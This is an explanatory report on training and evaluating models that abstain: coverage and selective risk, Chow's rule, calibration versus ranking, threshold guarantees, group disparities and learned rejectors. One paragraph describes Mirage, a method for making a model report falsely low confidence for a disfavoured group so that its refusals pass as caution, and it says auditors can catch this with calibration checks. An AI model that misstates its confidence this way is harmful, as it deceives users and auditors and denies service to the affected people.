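# Selective prediction and abstention as a training objective

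## What abstention is and how it is scored

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that can abstain, which means giving no answer to an input. An ordinary classifier labels every input, and an ordinary language model replies to every question. Abstention is useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Engineers who built early pattern-recognition machines called it "rejection."

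Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. "I don't know" would have been a better reply each time.

Such a reply involves two decisions, which date to give and whether to give one at all. Developers have usually trained models for the first and added the second afterwards, by computing a confidence score for each answer and withholding the answers that score too low (post-hoc selection). The question is whether developers should also train models to decide when to withhold an answer, or whether training for accuracy and then setting a threshold is enough.

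In this report, abstention means declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, describes abstentions as responses in which the model does not hazard a guess. Declining to answer a question with a false premise also counts, since no direct answer could be right. This report does not cover safety refusals, which are made for a different reason. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may have a correct answer, but its developer has trained it to withhold that answer because of what a reader could do with it, and the more accurate the answer, the stronger the reason to refuse.

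### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

A selective classifier consists of a predictor *f*, which maps an input *x* to an answer, and a selector *g*, which maps *x* to 1 (release the answer) or 0 (abstain). In most practical systems, *g* releases the answer when a confidence score reaches a threshold *t*. For neural networks, a popular score is the highest class probability in the network's output (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

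Two numbers describe how such a pair behaves on *N* test inputs with true answers *y*. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers alone:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{number of released answers with } f(x_i) \neq y_i}{\text{number of released answers}}$$

Coverage and selective risk are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. A model that abstains on everything makes no mistakes, and its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) leaves undefined.

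OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. O4-mini has slightly higher accuracy and much higher coverage (99% against 48%), but its selective risk is also higher, at 75/99, or about 76%, compared with 26/48, or about 54%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

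Two models can be compared on how well they choose which answers to withhold only at matched coverage, when both answer the same share of questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answers half as many questions as o4-mini, and answering fewer usually lowers the error rate by itself, so its lower error rate doesn't show that it chooses better. If a hypothetical perfect filter had cut o4-mini's answers to the same 48% of questions, o4-mini would have answered 24% of all questions correctly and 24% incorrectly. Its selective risk would then have been 50%, slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini's.

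Leaderboards also rank models differently when they penalise errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, found that xAI's Grok 4 gave the largest share of correct answers on its factual test, AA-Omniscience, while Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first on an index that penalises errors. Even the best models then scored only slightly above zero on that index. Among the models of autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% of answers correct, but scores 46 on the index.

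Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk. Moving the threshold from strict to lax gives a series of pairs, which form the risk–coverage curve. For example, five answers sorted from most to least confident might be right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Answers released | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
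| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

The area under this curve (AURC) is the mean of the last column in this example, about 0.197, and lower is better. The risk drops between the third and fourth rows because a right answer ranks below a wrong one in confidence. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when the required coverage is drawn uniformly at random. Hardly anyone runs a system that way, so a system can have a good AURC and still perform poorly at the one coverage a user cares about.

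AURC also mixes two abilities: answering correctly and ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. With three right answers out of five, even a perfect order (right, right, right, wrong, wrong) gives an area of 0.13, so only about 0.067 of the 0.197 comes from bad ordering. A second model that gets four of the five right, but whose confidence is pure noise, has an expected selective risk of 1/5 at every coverage. Its expected AURC is therefore 0.2, almost the same as the first model's, although its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Rabanser and Papernot repeat the objection that area scores favour models that are already accurate at full coverage, and instead measure how far a model falls short of the perfect order for its own accuracy. Separating the two abilities is necessary to tell whether abstention training improved the model's abstention or only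 its answers.

### Chow's rule

The classical answer to where the threshold should go comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, credit Chow with showing that the optimal criterion for rejection is a threshold. Highleyman (1962) assigned no loss to a correct reading and a smaller loss to a rejection than to an error. Franc and colleagues trace the usual form of the cost-based model to a later paper by Chow, published in 1970.

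An error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of *d*, which is between 0 and 1. We assume for now that we know the true probability of each class given the input.

1. Answering with a particular class costs 1 whenever that class is wrong, so the expected cost is one minus its probability.
2. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class. Write *p* for its probability; the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
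3. Abstaining costs *d* whatever the truth is.
4. No budget ties one input to another, so the total cost is lowest when each input gets its own cheaper option. Answer when 1 − *p* ≤ *d*, which is to say when *p* ≥ 1 − *d*.

This is Chow's rule. When guessing and abstaining have the same expected loss, either will do. If *d* is too high, the rule never abstains. With two classes, for example, the more probable class always has probability at least 1/2, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining when *d* is 1/2 or more.

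*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining. The rule predicts the positive class when its probability is above 0.8, predicts the negative class when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same prediction. A selector only has to place the probability on the correct side of each threshold, and its estimate of the exact value can be quite inaccurate. For this reason, some researchers train a selector directly. Because the loss jumps between 0, *d* and 1, it provides no gradient to follow, so they train on a smooth approximation called a surrogate loss.

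Errors often differ in severity. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the medical example of missing a disease, which is usually far more harmful than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test. To account for this, the rule uses the expected loss of the best available answer in place of 1 − *p*, and the model answers when that loss is below the penalty for abstaining.

Research on language models tends to state the same trade-off in points. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one loses λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is at least zero when *p* ≥ λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 3 the threshold is 3/4, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Terven and colleagues describe the same choice on a third scale, in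 which the threshold τ appears directly in the scores.

| Scale | Right | Wrong | No answer | Answer when *p* is at least | Value for a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's costs | 0 | 1 | *d* | 1 − *d* | *d* = 1/4 |
| Points with a penalty | +1 | −λ | 0 | λ/(1 + λ) | λ = 3 |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − τ | −τ | 0 | τ | τ = 3/4 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test question's instructions, along with the resulting penalty for a wrong answer, *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a threshold *t*. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Ordinary accuracy grading is the case λ = 0. Its threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. With a penalty of more than 1/364 of a point, abstaining would be better than guessing the birthday.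 Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

With λ = 3, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 78 = −56 per hundred SimpleQA questions on this scale, and its o4-mini scores 24 − 225 = −201, even though o4-mini is slightly more accurate. Answering "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which is better than either model. Even with λ = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, scores −4.

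Choosing *d* or λ can be hard because, as Franc and colleagues point out, the harm of an error and the harm of a rejection may be measured in different units. They analyse two alternatives. A designer can cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They proved that Chow's cost model and both alternatives have the same kind of solution. The predictor is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest expected loss when it has to answer every input. The selector abstains when that classifier's expected loss on an input is above a threshold, and uses a weighted coin toss for inputs exactly on the threshold if there are enough of them to matter.

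The theorem assumes access to the true probabilities. Under that assumption, abstention training is unnecessary, because the best predictor for a selective system is the one accuracy training already aims at, and the best selector is a cut-off. But a trained model has only estimates of the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when these estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. Any case for abstention training therefore has to rest on errors in the estimates.

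### Calibration, ranking and proper scoring rules

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns a confidence of 0.8 to a thousand answers, about eight hundred of them should be correct. Chow's rule depends on calibration because it compares the stated confidence with a fixed threshold. Under λ = 3, a model that reports 0.9 confidence on answers that are right only 60% of the time will give all of those answers and score an average of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on each.

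Ranking quality is how reliably right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. The five answers above contain six right–wrong pairs, and five are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Changing the scores without changing their order can ruin calibration but does not affect AUROC.

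A proper scoring rule is a way of marking probability reports that gives the best expected mark to the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is one, and lower is better. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model reports *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*, so an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared one, and *p* were 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 would have a penalty of only 0.3, so a model trained on that rule would learn to overstate its confidence. Under the Brier score, the same two reports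 have expected penalties of 0.21 and 0.3. Terven and colleagues caution that an average Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a lower score does not by itself show which has improved.

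## What a confidence score must get right for abstention to work

A confidence score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for abstention because any threshold releases either every answer or none.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The table includes the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups,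 weighted by group size.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.048 | 0.16 | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | B |

An investor who has to bet on every stock should use model A, but one who can pass on a stock may well prefer model B and act only on its 0.6 answers, which cover 40% of stocks and contain no errors.

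Model B's fault is also easy to repair. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.75, it would never answer, although its 0.6 answers are always right. Anyone with some labelled examples could notice this and lower the threshold, or relabel 0.6 as 1. Relabelling can't help model A, because its right and wrong answers have the same score. Calibration therefore matters most when the penalties for errors and abstentions fix the threshold in advance, and developers can often correct it after training. Ranking is harder to correct afterwards, so abstention training would most need to improve ranking.

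### The gap to a perfect ordering

A perfect ordering releases every right answer before any wrong one. If a model's accuracy on all inputs is *a*, a perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 at any coverage *c* up to *a*. Beyond that point it has to release wrong answers too, and accuracy falls to *a*/*c*. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the shortfall from this curve:

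$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{accuracy among the answers released at coverage } c$$

In the earlier example of five answers, accuracy at 60% coverage is 2/3, while a perfect ordering would give 1, so the gap is 1/3. The gap is zero at the other four coverage levels, so the average gap is 1/15, or about 0.067, the amount attributed earlier to bad ordering. Researchers call this average the excess AURC.

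No confidence score is guaranteed to close the whole gap, because the perfect ordering uses knowledge of which answers turned out to be right. Suppose that every answer has a 60% chance of being right and nothing distinguishes one from another. At 60% coverage, the perfect ordering selects only right answers, while the answers a real selector chooses are right 60% of the time on average. The gap is 40 percentage points, even if the selector correctly assigns every answer a confidence of 60%.

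Rabanser and Papernot give an upper bound on the gap that has five terms:

- Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the released inputs.
- Model limits are the extra errors that the actual model makes on those inputs.
- Ranking error compares the inputs that the model releases with an equal number on which it is most likely to be right. It is the difference in expected accuracy between the two sets.
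- Sampling noise comes from measuring on a finite test set, and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.
- A remainder covers imperfect optimisation and test data that differ from the training data.

The paper's printed formula for model limits does not match its description of them, so the list here uses the description. The paper calls the bound an error budget, but the terms overlap. Label noise and model limits together equal the expected error rate among released answers, and the gap cannot exceed that rate because no ordering has an accuracy above 1. The bound is therefore more useful for listing causes than for measuring how much each contributes.

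Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, compare four ways of getting a confidence score. The plain score is the top class probability. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs, called logits, by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Self-adaptive training adds an abstain class and revises the labels of uncertain examples as training proceeds. A deep ensemble combines five separately trained networks. Rabanser reports these results, with the average gap first in each cell and the ECE second:

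| Confidence score | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely reduced its gap. It never changes a predicted label, so a change in accuracy cannot explain this result. Self-adaptive training, the only method here that includes abstention in training, reduced the gap on all three networks, but the ensemble reduced it more. Both of these methods can also change accuracy, which makes their gains harder to interpret.

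The drop from 0.086 to 0.033 between the small network and ResNet-18, the largest in the table, has the same problem. A model with accuracy *a* and random confidence has an average gap of −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so a more accurate model can have a smaller gap without ranking its answers any better. This also affects Rabanser and Papernot's figures for Gemma 3, an openly available Google language model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082 between the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions, while accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5%. For the smaller version, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute that difference to label noise, but accuracy presumably differed a great deal too.

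They also tested whether the confidence score leaves ranking information unused. They trained a small network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether its answer was wrong, and compared these predictions with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the small network gained little over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a clear advantage over the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but little over self-adaptive training or ensembles. On photographs of 196 car models, it improved on every score except the ensemble's. The comparison uses squared error, so some of the advantage could come from better calibration, but temperature scaling did not remove it. The internal features of some networks evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the top probability.

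### Why recalibration rarely changes the order

Many recalibration methods replace each confidence *s* with *f*(*s*), where *f* is a function fitted on held-out answers. If *f* is strictly increasing, it keeps the answers in the same order. The most confident 60% are therefore the same answers before and after, and the risk–coverage curve stays the same. Only the number of answers above a fixed threshold, such as 0.75, changes. A function with flat stretches can make selection worse. For instance, histogram binning gives every answer in a bin the same score, so the choice among them becomes arbitrary.

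Language models show a similar pattern. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. Their method learns from whether two responses to the same question agree, so it needs no answer key. Recalibrating an existing score with this agreement data substantially reduced calibration error. Learning a new score from the model's internal state also improved ranking and selective prediction. Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, so a model that reliably repeats the same mistake will get high confidence scores.

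Temperature scaling is a partial exception, because it rescales the logits and not the confidence itself. At temperature *T*, the top probability is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

where *g*ⱼ is the distance from the top logit down to that of rival class *j*. With two classes there is one distance, and the input with the larger distance ranks higher at every temperature. With three or more classes, two inputs can change places:

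| Logits | Top probability at *T* = 1 | Top probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, −10) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The input with logits (2, 1.5, −10) has one close rival to the top logit, and the other input has two that are further away. Lowering the temperature shrinks the weight of distant rivals faster than that of close ones, so the order of the two inputs reverses once *T* falls below about 0.72. The order depends only on the closest rival when *T* is near zero, and on how far the top logit is above the average logit when *T* is very high.

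A pair swaps if its crossing point lies anywhere between 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the two sums in the formula must be equal at exactly the right temperature, but that is a much stronger condition than a swap requires. How often swaps happen has to be measured, and the measurements seem to conflict. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that it slightly worsened the separation of right from wrong answers, and that even a temperature chosen on the test set brought a negligible gain.

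Whether temperature scaling raises or lowers a model's confidence probably explains much of the disagreement. In the study by Galil and colleagues, models with a fitted temperature below 1 tended to gain, and those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose. Zhu and colleagues set out to study overconfidence, which normally takes a temperature above 1 to correct.

Methods that improve calibration during training can alter the order of the scores much more. Zhu and colleagues tested several on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but also lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which replaces the 100% target for the correct class with a slightly lower one, reduced AUROC to 81.9%. It made the network less confident in its right answers, so their scores overlapped more with those of its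 wrong answers. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, reduced the ECE to 1.60% and left AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7%. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs can also make confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Training can improve ranking as well, even when the training objective doesn't involve abstention. Of the training methods that Galil and colleagues compared, distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, helped both AUROC and ECE the most. It often helped even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures.

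### The dispute over what to optimise

AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so the model with the better AURC can be the wrong choice for a cautious user. Galil and colleagues compare two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet has the better accuracy and AURC, but its accuracy on ImageNet does not exceed 95% at any threshold, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. Galil and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparing models of different accuracy, and coverage at the required accuracy when an application has such a requirement.

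AUROC has the opposite weakness because it ignores how many answers are right. Model B above gets a perfect score with 40% accuracy, and a training method could raise AUROC by adding wrong answers that are easy to flag. Excess AURC was meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the area for a perfect ordering, but the −*a* ln *a* calculation shows it does not.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, locate the trouble in the denominator of selective risk. At low coverage the denominator is small, so one confident error has a large effect. Among 1,000 ranked answers, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. They propose dividing the released errors by all inputs, whether or not the model answers them. Under this rule the error in first place counts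 only twice as much as the one in the middle. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, has a simple formula:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Lower values are better, and improving either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves this metric, which is not true of AURC. In Traub and colleagues' comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to this metric changed the top three on five datasets. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network with an option to abstain, had better accuracy and better ranking than a score based on randomly switching off parts of the network. AURC still favoured the latter because of a handful of very confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

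AUGRC still combines two abilities in a fixed proportion. It gives model A 0.025 and model B 0.18, so an investor who can pass on stocks would choose model A if they relied on it. AURC's heavy weight on confident errors also suits someone who will release only a few answers and needs them to be right. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold for judging a deployed system, and intend AUGRC for comparing methods in general. The choice of measure matters more when it is used as a training objective, as AURC has been for some language models.

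### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who knows what error rate users will tolerate can set the threshold on held-out labelled questions, without calibrated scores. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate, but a low observed rate may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use an upper confidence bound instead:

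1. Choose a cap on selective risk, such as 5%, and an acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, also 5% here.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the released held-out answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute the highest true error rate that is still compatible with those counts.
4. Accept the threshold if this rate is below the cap, and search for the accepted threshold with the highest coverage.

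For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 released answers without an error are enough to cap the error rate at 5% with 95% confidence. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of 59 correct answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A 1% cap requires 299 answers without an error. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 examples, and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps.

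Conformal methods offer a related guarantee, often about a different quantity. One version limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. With 999 held-out questions and a limit of 5%, it picks the lowest confidence threshold that allows at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5%, averaged over possible held-out sets. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

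These guarantees hold for good and bad confidence scores alike, but a bad score lowers coverage. With model A and a 1% cap on selective risk, hardly any held-out set would yield a passing threshold, so the system would almost never answer. The guarantees also assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so they may not hold under distribution shift. Finally, they apply only to the average error rate, which can be 5% when nine-tenths of the released answers have an error rate of 2% and the rest have one of 32%.

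### What an average curve hides

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) examines five datasets in which an irrelevant attribute often accompanies the correct label. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet.

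Jones and colleagues divided each of five datasets into groups by label and attribute, trained ordinary classifiers, and raised the confidence threshold below which the classifiers abstain. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and the attribute is gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

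They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. The accuracy gained by abstaining was going disproportionately to groups whose accuracy was already higher.

Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, its accuracy is 69% without abstention and 82% with a threshold of 1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. They proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention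 raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

The remedy they tested, group distributionally robust optimisation, changes how the predictor is trained but not the abstention rule. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With models trained this way, abstention improved accuracy in the worst groups on all five datasets, at a rate close to the reference, although small gaps remained on two. The method needs group labels during training, which developers often lack. Rabanser and Papernot, who cite the finding, recommend reporting the selective-classification gap separately for sensitive groups.

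An institution could also use abstention to disadvantage a group deliberately. Rabanser describes how it could train a model to report low confidence for people it would prefer not to serve, then present the refusals as caution. The training method, Mirage, lowers confidence in a chosen region of inputs while keeping the predicted labels, so accuracy stays high. An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking calibration, because the model is right in that region far more often than its confidence implies, if the labelled reference data include enough people like those affected.

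## When a separately learned rejector beats a confidence threshold

Abstention training can help only if a model's probability estimates contain errors, since Chow's rule is otherwise optimal. One way to train for abstention is to learn a rejector, a second function of the input that decides whether the system abstains. The argument for learning one separately has three steps:

1. Accuracy training finds the true probabilities if data are unlimited and the model class (the set of functions that training can choose from) contains them.
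2. Real data are finite, and many model classes do not contain the true probabilities.
3. An accuracy-trained model's confidence can therefore rank inputs wrongly, and a function trained to decide on abstention may rank them better.

Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) make the first step precise in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*. They studied cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If a model's expected cross-entropy is within ε of the lowest possible value, thresholding its top probability gives an expected penalty for errors and abstentions at most √(2ε) above that of the best possible selective classifier. For example, an ε of 0.0002 guarantees a penalty within 0.02 of the optimum. For models that predict a number instead of a class, *When No-Rejection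 Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) similarly concludes that ignoring abstention while training the predictor hurts only when the function class is not rich enough.

The third step is qualified with "may" because the rejector must also be learned from finite data and chosen from a limited class. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the loss measured on the training data. The bound has separate terms for the flexibility of the predictor and of the rejector, so a very flexible rejector can overfit too.

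### A case that defeats every threshold

Cortes and colleagues describe a one-dimensional problem in which the best predictor's confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. For a numerical example, let the inputs be uniform on 0 to 10. The label is negative below 3, positive from 3 to 8, and equally likely to be either from 8 to 10. The predictor is linear with its boundary at 3, its confidence is the distance from 3, and the loss for abstaining is *d* = 0.2.

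| Rule | Cost of errors | Cost of abstaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Abstain within 1 of the boundary | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Abstain within 5 of the boundary | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Abstain above 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Confidence is highest at *x* = 10, where the predictor is right half the time, so a confidence threshold can't reject inputs there without first rejecting easy ones. Even if the boundary is moved, no distance threshold brings the loss below 0.10. A separate linear rejector, *r*(*x*) = 8 − *x*, which abstains when *r*(*x*) ≤ 0, has a loss of 0.04.

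A richer predictor that could output probabilities of 0, 1 and 0.5 in the three regions would also solve the problem, because Chow's rule would then abstain above 8. Some kinds of recalibration would work too. On held-out data, answers more than 5 away from the boundary would be right only half the time, so a developer could relabel those distances as 50% confidence. That works only because no input below 3 is so far from the boundary. If the boundary were at 5 and the coin flips still above 8, distances over 3 would cover both 0 to 2, where the predictor is always right, and 8 to 10. Answers at those distances would be right 75% of the time, so the best rule based on distance would abstain on all of them and cost 0.08, while the separate rejector would still cost 0.04.

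Learning the two functions together can also improve the predictor, which no longer has to fit inputs that the system won't answer. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to the labels (−1 and +1) by least squares and puts the boundary where the line crosses zero. With the label change back at 3, the coin flips move the boundary to 3.72, and the predictor gets 7.2% of all inputs wrong, not counting its errors on the coin flips. Fitting only the inputs below 8 puts the boundary at 3.29 and reduces those errors to 2.9%.

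### The abstention loss and its surrogates

For a predictor *f* and a rejector *r*, the abstention loss on an input *x* with true label *y* is

$$L(f,r,x,y) = \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)>0] + d\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)\leq 0]$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. A tiny change in the weights of *f* or *r* almost never changes an answer or a decision to abstain, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Direct search is no way out in general. According to *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023), minimising a loss of this kind is NP-hard even when only the rejector can change, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

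Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the abstention loss to its minimum. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, built one for two classes by bending the hinge loss of support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers. The model gives each input a score, answers with the sign of the score, and abstains when the score is close to zero. Let *z* be the score multiplied by the true label, −1 or +1, so that *z* is positive when the sign is right. The loss is

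$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - az & z < 0 \\ 1 - z & 0 \leq z < 1 \\ 0 & z \geq 1 \end{cases} \qquad a = \frac{1-d}{d}$$

The ordinary hinge loss has *a* = 1. With *d* = 0.2, *a* is 4, so the penalty for a wrong sign rises four times as steeply. If the positive class has probability η, scores of +1, 0 and −1 have expected losses of 5(1 − η), 1 and 5η. These are the costs of answering "positive", abstaining and answering "negative", each divided by *d*. The best score is therefore +1 when η is above 0.8, −1 when it is below 0.2, and 0 in between, as Chow's rule requires. Under the ordinary hinge loss, the three expected losses are 2(1 − η), 1 and 2η, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 both get a score of +1 and the score does not distinguish them. Bartlett and Wegkamp also proved that, if the model abstains on scores between −1/2 and 1/2, its excess abstention loss is at most 2*d* times its excess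 surrogate loss.

This method trains for abstention but still thresholds a single function, so a linear score fails on the coin-flip problem as before. Cortes and colleagues instead trained a score *s* and a rejector *r* together, with the surrogate

$$\max\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x) - y\,s(x)\big),\; d\left(1 - \frac{r(x)}{1-2d}\right),\; 0\right)$$

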